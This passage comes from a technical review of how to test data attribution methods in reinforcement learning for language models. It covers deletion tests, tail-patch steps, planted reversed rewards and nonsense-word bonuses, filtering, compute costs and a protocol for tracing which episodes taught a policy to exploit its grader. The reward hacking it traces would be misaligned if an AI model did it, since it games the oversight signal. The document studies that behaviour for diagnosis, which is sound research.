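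In reinforcement learning, the random set also has to come from the same rounds as the top-ranked set. Otherwise the comparison partly measures whether early episodes matter more than late ones. In GRPO, the random set should also come from groups with mixed rewards, since groups with identical rewards contribute little or nothing to training.

### One-step tests

The tail-patch test needs no retraining. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a version in which the experimenter puts a query's top-ranked examples into one minibatch and updates the final model once on it. The tail-patch score is the resulting change in the log-probability of the query's correct text, averaged over many queries.

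Li and colleagues used this test on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, for which an LDS would have required too much compute. To justify the test, they compared it with the LDS on GPT2-small and found a nearly linear relationship across methods and settings. The exception was RepSim, which ranks examples by how similar the model's activations on them are to its activations on the query. Li and colleagues suspect that RepSim deviates because it doesn't use gradients, so its top examples are not the ones that produce the largest updates.

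That exception limits what the alignment can establish. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in the query's log-probability is approximately

learning rate × average dot product of the query's gradient with the examples' gradients

This is the same quantity that TracIn adds up over training, calculated at one checkpoint. The test therefore relies on much the same approximation as the methods it checks, although real steps are larger than the formula assumes. On the 7-billion-parameter model, plain dot products had a tail-patch score of 0.41%, compared with 0.99% for LoRIF, which also uses curvature.

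A training step on almost any text could change the query's probability a little, so the test needs a random control. *STRIDE* (2026) subtracts the change produced by a step on random examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a tail-patch score for open-ended text, where no single training example is the right answer, and checks the score with a full retraining experiment.

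For online reinforcement learning, the main problem is that a one-step test ends before the policy has generated any new episodes. In the earlier example, deleting an exploit episode lowered the final exploit rate by 15 percentage points, and 9 of those points came from changes in the later data. A one-step test would miss those 9 points, and it would also miss whether later updates amplified or erased the episode's direct effect. Liu and colleagues found that in LunarLander, scores based on a single round tend to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode, an error that a one-step test cannot detect.

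The final model is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of an early episode. Suppose an exploit's key token had a probability of 5% when the policy first produced it and 99% at the end of training. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw score for that token is one minus the probability, so the same episode would push that score up only 1/95 as strongly at the end as it did originally. The experimenter could instead apply the step at the checkpoint where the episode arose and let training continue, but this would no longer be a one-step test.

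### Planted data

An experimenter can also insert episodes with a known fault and check whether the method finds them. For example, they can reverse the reward of a random 2% of responses, train once, and count how many of the reversed responses rank near the top. Because these responses are chosen at random, they are comparable to the others except in their reward.

Nautiyal's nonsense-word experiment is the most thorough example in reinforcement learning. In the main runs, responses containing the planted word could receive a bonus only during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps. Nautiyal took the N top-ranked episodes, where N was the number of boosted episodes, and measured what share of them were boosted. The attribution methods scored 38 to 42%, compared with about 9% by chance, but the gradient-size baseline scored 39 to 42%.

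Both had mostly separated steps that changed the weights from steps that did not. Among the early steps that changed the weights, every method scored within about three percentage points of chance. Because all the episodes in a step shared one gradient, a perfect ranking of steps could have scored at most 58%, even over the whole run.

Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each response and tested how often a method ranked a response with the planted word above one from the same group without it. At first, ranking the responses by how probable the policy found them did at least as well as every gradient method. After a correction for this, the results depended on the seed:

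| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 73% |
| 1 | 62% | 52% |
| 2 | 63% | 74% |

With a new set of responses from seed 1's checkpoint, the figure for gradient direction fell from 62% to 53%, where chance is 50%. Nautiyal had required in advance that direction clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and no seed met that standard. This part of the study used newly generated responses because the training logs did not include the original text. It therefore tested whether gradients can identify responses that contain the behaviour, not whether they can identify the episodes that caused it.

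The signal was clearer for individual tokens. The gradient of the planted word's tokens aligned on all three seeds with a target built from real responses, but not with one built by placing the word at the start of a reply. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for language models fine-tuned on fictitious facts. The evidence for a fact was concentrated in a small part of each document, so averaging scores over the whole document diluted it. Redundant documents and distractors also made attribution worse, and repeated exploits could have the same effect in GRPO.

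Some tests use faults that the experimenter did not plant. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, includes filtering out toxic and biased examples. No attribution method was best on all its tasks, and simpler baselines were competitive. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used attribution to detect biased labels in the human feedback that trains reward models.

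*Learning from the Right Rollouts* found that, among PPO episodes that reached the correct answer, flawed reasoning was more common in those with negative scores. GPT-4o labelled the reasoning, and its labels matched human judgement in 93 of 100 checked cases. The scores measured how well an episode's gradient agreed with that of reference solutions people preferred, so a low score may mean only that the reasoning looked unlike those solutions. The result does not show that the flawed episodes harmed the policy.

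A planted label identifies what the experimenter inserted, which may differ from what affected the policy. If a wrongly rewarded response had no lasting effect, an accurate method should give it a low score, but would then fail the test. Deleting the planted items and retraining, as Nautiyal did in a closely matched set-up, shows whether they affected the policy. Planted data can also be too easy to find. Nautiyal concedes that simple rules, such as searching for the planted word, nearly reproduce the correct answer. A method that finds a planted nonsense word might still fail on a behaviour with no such marker.

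### Better training after filtering

If removing low-scoring data improves training, the scores are useful at least for deciding which data to discard. Hu and colleagues developed iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), an algorithm that discards some of the negative-scoring records in every round before updating the policy. IIF reduced the number of rounds in games and robot tasks. It also made a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic, with about a third of the rounds and a sixth of the running time that standard PPO needed for a comparable result.

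RINSE, Liu and colleagues' filter, looks up to five rounds ahead. It matched standard PPO's performance with 42.8% fewer rollouts on average across six tasks, ranging from 25% fewer on Ant to 55% fewer on HalfCheetah. It also needed fewer rollouts than IIF on all six tasks when both discarded the same share of data.

#### Evidence that the scores helped

Hu and colleagues checked their scores by retraining single rounds without the negative-scoring records. In four environments, they also retrained without a similar number of randomly chosen records. Removing the negative-scoring records mostly raised the return, while removing random ones mostly lowered it. One exception was a round of a driving task in which standard PPO had made the policy worse.

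Random filtering throughout training also did significantly worse than standard PPO, so having less data does not explain IIF's gains. Simpler filters were unreliable. One that discarded records whose advantage had the wrong sign worked about as well as IIF in FrozenLake, but no better than standard PPO in MiniGrid, a larger navigation task.

These experiments show that removing the negative-scoring records as a group usually helped within the same round. Hu and colleagues did not compare individual scores with leave-one-out effects or calculate an LDS. When Liu and colleagues later tested TracIn over two rounds, its LDS on Ant was no better than chance. Yet in the same paper, IIF, which uses TracIn scores, needed 14% fewer rollouts than standard PPO on Ant. The lowest scores may be informative even if the rest of the ranking is not, or part of the gain may have another cause.

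#### Other reasons filtering can help

One possible cause is how IIF calculates its scores. To save computation, it uses only the weights from the start of the round and treats the training batch as its own test set. At those weights, the gradient of the surrogate return is the batch's average policy gradient, apart from details such as how the program normalises advantages. A record's score is therefore roughly the dot product of its gradient with the average, and IIF removes records whose gradients oppose that average.

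Suppose four records have gradients of +3, +2, 0 and −1 along one direction. Removing the last record raises the average from 1 to 1.67, so the update becomes two thirds larger, whether or not that record was misleading. Hu and colleagues describe the effect of such filtering as purifying the learning signal and amplifying PPO's improvement. But a higher learning rate would also make the update larger, and comparing against a random filter does not control for update size, because random deletion leaves the average gradient unchanged in expectation.

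Step size is probably not the whole explanation. The Adam optimiser largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, yet IIF also helped in BipedalWalker, where Hu and colleagues used Adam. Filtering also reduces the number of updates per round, which could help if PPO was taking too many. In FrozenLake, the time spent on updates fell by a quarter. The random filter controls for the number of updates if it discards as much as IIF does.

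How much data is discarded also matters. Hu and colleagues tried several shares of the negative-scoring records and reported the best one for each environment, which ranged from 6.25% to 50%. In LunarLander, discarding all the negative-scoring records reduced the number of rounds by only 9% on average, compared with 28% for the best share. Liu and colleagues' toxicity experiment discarded 10% of the data instead of about half, and IIF was only slightly faster than standard PPO, though other settings also differed.

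RINSE changes more than the data. It also adds a second training pass, modifies the objective, and ends a window of rounds early if the return falls. When Liu and colleagues used windows of fixed length instead, training was slow and erratic on Ant and BipedalWalker, two tasks where RINSE had improved the policy most, so the gains on those tasks depend on the window rule as well as the scores. A fair control would keep both passes, the objective and the window rule, but delete records at random rather than by score.

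Extra information can also explain a gain. The filter in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* outperformed ordinary PPO in most comparisons and did better than discarding a random half of the episodes, but it calculated its scores with reference solutions that the ordinary PPO run did not use. An experimenter could separate the value of attribution from that of the solutions by giving PPO the same solutions, for example through a small amount of supervised training.

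### Which claim each test supports

| Test | Claim it can support | Control or check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the top-ranked or bottom-ranked items | These items jointly affect the target in the predicted direction | A random deletion of equal size from the same rounds |
| Tail-patch | One more update on these items would change the target now | A step on random items |
| Planted data | The method can find this kind of inserted item | Rankings by gradient size, response probability and text search, plus retraining without the planted items |
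| Filtering during training | Filtering with these scores improves training in this set-up | Random filtering with the same procedure, and a retuned learning rate |
| LDS | Summed scores predict which random groups have larger effects | A correction for seed noise |
| Paired single deletions | The scores predict the average effects of individual items | Enough seeds to measure each effect |

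## The cost for language models

Tests with hundreds or thousands of retraining runs have so far used games, simulated robots and fairly small supervised models. One reinforcement learning run on a language model can take from a few GPU-hours to 100,000 (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), so the available computing time largely determines which tests are possible.

### The cost formula

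total cost = (*M* × *R* + *B*) × (*f* × *C* + *E*)

*M* is the number of data subsets, *R* the number of seeds per subset and *B* the number of baseline runs. *C* is the compute for a full training run, *f* the fraction of that compute each test run repeats, and *E* the compute for evaluating one final policy. An LDS test needs no baseline runs because it only ranks the subsets. The original run, which produced the episodes, adds to the total compute unless it has already been done.

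Suppose a full run costs 1,000 GPU-hours. Leaving out baselines and evaluation, three designs would cost:

| Design | Deletion runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 subsets, 32 seeds each, all of training | 3,200 | 3,200,000 |
| 32 subsets, two seeds each, all of training | 64 | 64,000 |
| The same 64 runs, last tenth of training only | 64 | 6,400 |

Two baseline runs over the last tenth of training would add 200 GPU-hours. Evaluation adds proportionally more compute as the runs get shorter. If it takes 5 GPU-hours per policy, it adds 0.5% to the compute for a full run and 5% to the compute for a run over the last tenth. For a window of two or three updates, evaluation could take more compute than training.

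Using two seeds instead of 32 reduces accuracy the least. It lowers the raw score, but the two-seed correction offsets this on average, unless seeds contribute far more variance than the choice of subset. Using fewer subsets reduces accuracy more. If the noise ratio λ is 1, the corrected score has a standard error of about 0.10 in the largest design and 0.22 with 32 subsets and two seeds. That smaller design couldn't reliably distinguish a method with a true score of 0.2, about what RL-IF achieved on the simulated robots, from random. With 100 subsets and two seeds, the standard error is 0.12, and rerunning the last tenth of training takes 20,000 GPU-hours.

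*GRASP* (2026), a paper on attributing a model's behaviour to its pre-training data, tested how repeatable an LDS based on 30 subsets is. It retrained on the same subsets with three optimiser seeds, and its method scored 0.414 ± 0.046, close to the original 0.424. Because the subsets stayed the same, the ±0.046 excludes the variation from drawing different ones, which is the larger problem in a test with a single target.

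Rerunning only the last tenth of training restricts the test to episodes from that tenth, so it cannot cover an exploit that the policy learned early. For an episode halfway through training, *f* is 0.5. The experimenter can rerun a tenth from the middle and stop there, but the target then describes the policy at that point, not the finished model.

### Published training costs

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with training compute. Their paper also gives the costs of two well-known runs by others, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and ProRL. At the other end of the range, Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used about 100 GPU-hours for roughly 28 runs on a model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives the cost of one run and of the 64 runs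 in the smaller design above:

| Run | Model size | GPU-hours for one run | GPU-hours for 64 full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou, typical run | 1B | about 4 | about 230 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7B | 576 | 37,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 8B | 1,344 | 86,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, early comparisons | 8B | 3,500 to 4,000 | 224,000 to 256,000 |
| ProRL | 1.5B | 16,000 | 1 million |
| Khatri and colleagues, later comparisons | 8B | 16,000 | 1 million |
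| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B | 100,000 | 6.4 million |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 8B | 100,000 | 6.4 million |

The figures for 1.7B and 8B models come from *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports three and seven days per run, respectively, on eight H20 processors. The processors differ between rows, so the hours are only roughly comparable. Khatri and colleagues call their later comparisons "leave-one-out" experiments, but each left out a design choice rather than training data.

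Model size is a poor guide to how much compute a run needs, since the runs on 8B models differ by a factor of about 75. A full LDS test is feasible at Hou's scale. For the longest run, only a test over a short window is feasible. That run made 7,400 updates at about 13.5 GPU-hours each, so sixty-four deletion runs of ten updates would take about 8,600 GPU-hours, or 9% of the original run's compute.

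#### Generating episodes and updating weights

Replay avoids generating new training episodes. If generation takes a share *g* of the compute, a replay run uses (1 − *g*) × *f* × *C*. When *g* is 75%, the example takes 1,600 GPU-hours instead of 6,400. Generation often takes a large share, especially when responses are long, because language models write a response one token at a time but can process a finished response in a single pass.

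Exact figures for this share are hard to find. Khatri and colleagues generated and trained on separate processors but do not give the ratio between them. Hou gave each job one processor for training and one for generation, so replay would free half of the hardware. That may not be half of the work, because either processor may sit idle while waiting for the other.

Replay may save very little time in simulated control tasks. Liu and colleagues found that collecting episodes took 8% of each standard PPO round on Ant and 5% on HalfCheetah, though it took 44% on LunarLander. A round on Ant lasted about 19 seconds. At that speed, the 9,600 two-round retraining runs in their LDS test would take about 100 hours of computing, which is why using 32 seeds per group was feasible.

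The saving comes at the price of the recollection effect, so it is worth taking only when replay is the right test anyway.

### Seed noise at this scale

Hou trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, an open language model, with GRPO on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. With a correct grader, the trained model solved 44.4% of the test problems. Hou then reversed the grade on a random 10% of responses and trained with two seeds. These runs scored 42.1% and 45.9%, one below and one above the run with correct grades.

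Each run lasted 80 rounds of 256 responses, so about 2,000 rewards were wrong, yet runs with two seeds showed no detectable effect. Noise could explain this, but so could GRPO's normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which Hou argues cancel most of the average effect of random reversals. Still, if 2,000 wrong rewards are this hard to detect, comparing two unpaired runs is very unlikely to detect the effect of deleting one response.

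Several larger models show a similar spread between seeds:

| Training run | Target | Results by seed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou, 1B, 200 rounds, correct grader | GSM8K accuracy | 47.0, 50.3 | 2.3 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, 7B | AIME, one attempt | 7.6, 8.4, 8.7 | 0.6 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, 7B | AIME, at least one success in 256 attempts | 43.3, 44.4, 47.8 | 2.3 |
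| *MLToolBench*, 35B | Success on machine-learning tasks | 46.8, 48.0, 48.8 | 1.0 |

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a maths model with GRPO and tested it on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained an agent that builds machine-learning models, starting every run from the same checkpoint and varying only the task order and the sampling. *DAGent* (2026), which studies agents that do online research, reports standard deviations below 1.6 points over three seeds for its own method on an 8B model. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to three runs of one recipe and estimated a margin of error of ±2 points on the final pass rate.

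With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a half-point effect takes about 63 pairs of independent runs. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, that is about 2 million GPU-hours. The true requirement could be far higher or lower, because three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

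It is even harder to judge from three seeds whether pairing works. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* trained its own variant of GRPO on the same three seeds as ordinary GRPO. Calculated from its published scores, the correlation between paired runs is 0.97 for at least one success in 256 attempts and −1.0 for success on a single attempt. With only three points, both values could easily be due to chance, so an experimenter who hopes to save compute by sharing seeds needs a larger pilot.

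### What researchers have retrained

Nautiyal removed all the boosted episodes together, on a 1.5B model with three seeds. This is still the closest thing to a direct deletion test for GRPO on a language model. Other work on reinforcement learning for language models has retrained with even coarser changes, or has judged attribution scores by whether using them improves training.

#### Whole sources and leaked problems

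Huang and colleagues studied datasets for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. They traced 1.45 million problems to 20 original sources, such as competitions or websites. Their method estimates a source's value by training a model on that source alone and comparing it with the base model. Twenty such runs with a 1.7B-parameter model would take about 11,500 GPU-hours.

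This measures the effect of training on one source alone, compared with no training. Removing the same source from a mixture could have a very different effect, for example if the model can learn the same skills from another source. Huang and colleagues also label each problem by whether the base model solves it and whether the trained model does. A problem that only the trained model solves was learnable, but the model may have learned to solve it from other problems in the same source.

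The same paper does include real deletions. Huang and colleagues removed problems that had leaked from the test benchmarks, retrained, and compared average scores:

| Dataset | 1.7B, before and after removal | 8B, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 14.1, 14.7 | 24.4, 26.1 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 14.6, 15.0 | 29.4, 29.6 |

Only the 1.7-point change for DeepScaleR is clearly larger than the smaller seed effects above, and the comparison has no control in which the same amount of data is deleted at random. For DAPO at 8B, the paper gives a score of 29.3 for the cleaned dataset elsewhere, which would turn the gain into a small loss.

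#### Scores for prompts and responses

*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a training example's influence as its leave-one-out effect, meaning how much removing it changes the final training reward. Its estimator, RFT-Inf, approximates this by how well the example's gradient agrees with the average gradient of all the examples. The abstract reports higher reward and faster convergence as evidence but mentions no comparison between the scores and the measured effects of removing examples, so the reported support is the weaker kind that filtering experiments provide.

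Their follow-up, *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reweights the data at every step. They define influence over a single update and describe calculating it directly as intractable, since this takes at least one extra update and evaluation for every example in the batch. That is a good reason not to score all the data this way, but checking 50 examples from one batch would take only about 50 extra updates and would show whether the estimator gets even the one-step effect right.

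The paper instead supports its estimator with training gains of about 1 to 6% and an upper bound on the error. The bound shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, but so do the scores, so the bound does not guarantee that the scores are accurate, or even have the right sign, when the learning rate is small. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) scores whole prompts by the dot product of their gradients with those of held-out prompts.

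#### The toxicity experiment

Liu and colleagues used their filter, RINSE, while training the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B with PPO to write less toxic text. RINSE reached standard PPO's lowest toxicity more than three times as fast, although each step took about 1.5 times as long. A separate classifier measured the toxicity. At the same toxicity, the text was no less fluent or varied than standard PPO's.

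RINSE includes retraining on the filtered data, but not to test the attribution scores. The LDS and leave-one-out tests covered only control tasks. The toxicity comparison doesn't include a randomly filtered baseline, so the gain may not come from the scores.

An LDS test would have taken little compute here, because each round used only 64 responses of 30 tokens. With 32 groups, two seeds and a window of two rounds, the test would take 128 rounds of training, less than half of one 300-round run. Training would use 8,192 responses, and evaluating the 64 final policies on the paper's 200 test prompts would take another 12,800. The main difficulty would be a weak signal, since deleting a tenth of two rounds removes only about 13 responses.

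### Cheaper designs

#### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory each deletion run needs, because the trainer updates only a small set of added weights. They save little compute on generation, because the policy still generates every response. If the original run trained all its weights, a test with adapters also measures a different training process from the original.

Adapters don't necessarily reduce the noise either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained one supervised configuration with adapters on three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The paper calculated that it would need about 11 seeds per version to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Both were beyond its budget. Part of this noise comes from the adapters' random starting values, which the deletion runs can share.

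#### Short windows

The window that takes the least compute to test is not always the most informative. When Lee and colleagues removed 1% of the text blocks from windows in the training of a 152-million-parameter model, the effects on held-out loss varied 44 times less in the last window than in the first. Their tests still worked because they fixed all the randomness. If seed noise stayed constant while the effects shrank this much, λ would rise by a factor of about 1,900.

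Those results come from supervised training on text, but a similar decline is likely once a policy has settled on an exploit. A window around the rounds in which the behaviour first spreads is therefore better than one at the end of training, even though the later window takes less compute.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of a 16,000-GPU-hour run and closely predicted the second half. An experimenter could also shorten deletion runs by stopping them halfway and extrapolating, but with a margin of error of ±2 points, this would reveal only large effects. Extrapolating would also be risky for exploits, because they can appear suddenly and these curves describe a smooth rise in the pass rate.

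#### Coarser or better-chosen groups

Deleting larger groups of episodes requires fewer seeds, but the result identifies only a set of episodes. In GRPO, experimenters can also strengthen the signal without deleting more by choosing deletions only from responses that contribute to the gradient. At the start and end of Hou's standard runs, only 112 to 184 of the 256 responses in a batch belonged to GRPO groups with mixed rewards and so could contribute to the gradient. If half of the responses have no effect, drawing small deletion groups from the other half roughly doubles the signal variance and halves λ. This assumes training without a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

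#### Probabilities instead of sampled behaviour

Suppose a deletion lowers the rate of an exploit from 1.2% to 1.0%. Detecting this difference by sampling takes about 43,000 responses from each policy. If a recognisable piece of text marks the exploit, the experimenter can instead give both policies the same prompts and calculate the probability of that text. This takes one pass per prompt and has no sampling error.

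This target does not reduce seed noise, and it can miss the same exploit when it is worded differently. The prompts should include the beginnings of real responses, up to the point where the exploit could start, because the policy may rarely exploit the grader in its first few words. Before relying on this target, the experimenter should calculate it on several saved checkpoints and confirm that it rises and falls with the sampled exploit rate. The experimenter still needs sampled responses to support the final claim about behaviour.

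### From a small model to a large one

Many of these costs disappear if the experimenter can validate an attribution method on a small model and then use it on a large one. The most relevant evidence is the comparison of six training datasets by Huang and colleagues, who cleaned the five existing datasets of leaked problems and built a sixth, DAPO++:

| Training dataset | Average score, 1.7B model | Average score, 8B model |
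|---|---|---|
| DAPO++ | 15.7 | 29.6 |
| DAPO | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 14.7 | 26.1 |
| DeepMath | 15.4 | 25.1 |
| Skywork | 15.1 | 25.1 |
| OpenR1 | 14.0 | 25.0 |

The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.5, which unrelated rankings of six items would reach about one time in six. The best and worst datasets were the same at both sizes, but DeepMath scored 0.4 points higher than DAPO on the small model and 4.2 points lower on the 8B model. The small model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 across datasets, no larger than typical seed noise, so its ranking may be partly random. Someone who tested only the small model would have missed the largest difference on the 8B model.

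Khatri and colleagues warn that training methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot. Their warning applies to training length as well as model size, so results from a short run may not hold for a longer one, even on the right model.

Research on supervised fine-tuning is more encouraging. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* builds small stand-ins for a larger model and uses them to select its training data. For Qwen3-4B, a purpose-built 1.5B stand-in gave better results than an ordinary 1.7B model, so how the small model is made can matter more than its size. However, the measure of success is again better training, not agreement with the effects of deleting examples from the large model's training data.

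In online reinforcement learning, a small model also generates different episodes than the large model does. A test on the small model can show that an estimator works, but it cannot check the scores of particular episodes from the large model's run. Training the small model on the large model's responses would not solve this problem, because those responses would not come from the policy being trained.

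One reasonable approach is to run the same LDS test at two or three model sizes, check whether the corrected score stays stable, and then retrain the large model once without a top-ranked group and once without a random group. For models too large to retrain repeatedly, Quirke and colleagues provide a set of synthetic facts and test whether an attribution method retrieves the training texts that logically imply a given fact. This takes little compute, but it tests only retrieval, not the effect of removing training data.

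### A protocol for a fixed budget

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 GPU-hours to investigate an exploit that appeared around round 300 of a 500-round GRPO run. The original run cost 1,000 GPU-hours, or two per round. Before looking at any results, the engineer writes down the target, the deletion rule, the sign of the scores and the result that would count as success. One way to divide the budget is:

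| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rehearse the whole test on a 1B model | 20 short runs | 80 |
| 2. Check the pairing on the real model | 4 runs of 10 rounds | 80 |
| 3. Delete the suspected episodes of round 300 | 30 runs of 10 rounds | 600 |
| 4. Run an LDS test on round 300 | 200 runs of 10 rounds | 4,000 |
| 5. Follow the main deletion to the end | 12 runs of 200 rounds | 4,800 |
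| Evaluation of the policies from stages 2 to 5 | 246 policies | 440 |

1. The rehearsal is for finding programming errors. Its results say little about the large model.
2. An empty deletion should reproduce the baseline exactly, and so should deleting a response with zero advantage. If they do not, the engineer fixes the program or accepts that pairing will help less.
3. Ten seeds each get a baseline run, a run without the suspected episodes and a run without an equally large random group. If the suspected episodes change the target no more than the random ones do, an LDS test is premature. The engineer should try a more sensitive target, a longer window or a larger deletion.
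4. The test uses 100 random groups with the same two seeds for every group. After the first 20 groups, the engineer estimates λ. If it is very high, the remaining runs should go to fewer groups with more seeds. With a λ of 1, the standard error is about 0.12, so the test can recognise a good method but not a score of 0.2.
5. Four seeds each get the same three versions as in stage 3, this time up to round 500. This shows whether the effect lasts. Four pairs can reliably detect only an effect about twice as large as the standard deviation of the paired differences.

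All the runs generate new episodes. If the attribution method treats later data as fixed, stage 4 should use replay, which also costs less.

With a smaller budget, which stage to cut first depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know what caused the exploit can cut stage 4, since the deletions in stages 3 and 5 address that directly. A researcher who wants to know whether an attribution method works should keep stage 4 and cut stage 5.

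The paired differences from stage 3 also show whether testing a single episode is realistic. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the episode's expected effect is 0.1 points, the test needs about 200 pairs. Even with ten-round windows, testing that one episode would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, which is most of the budget.
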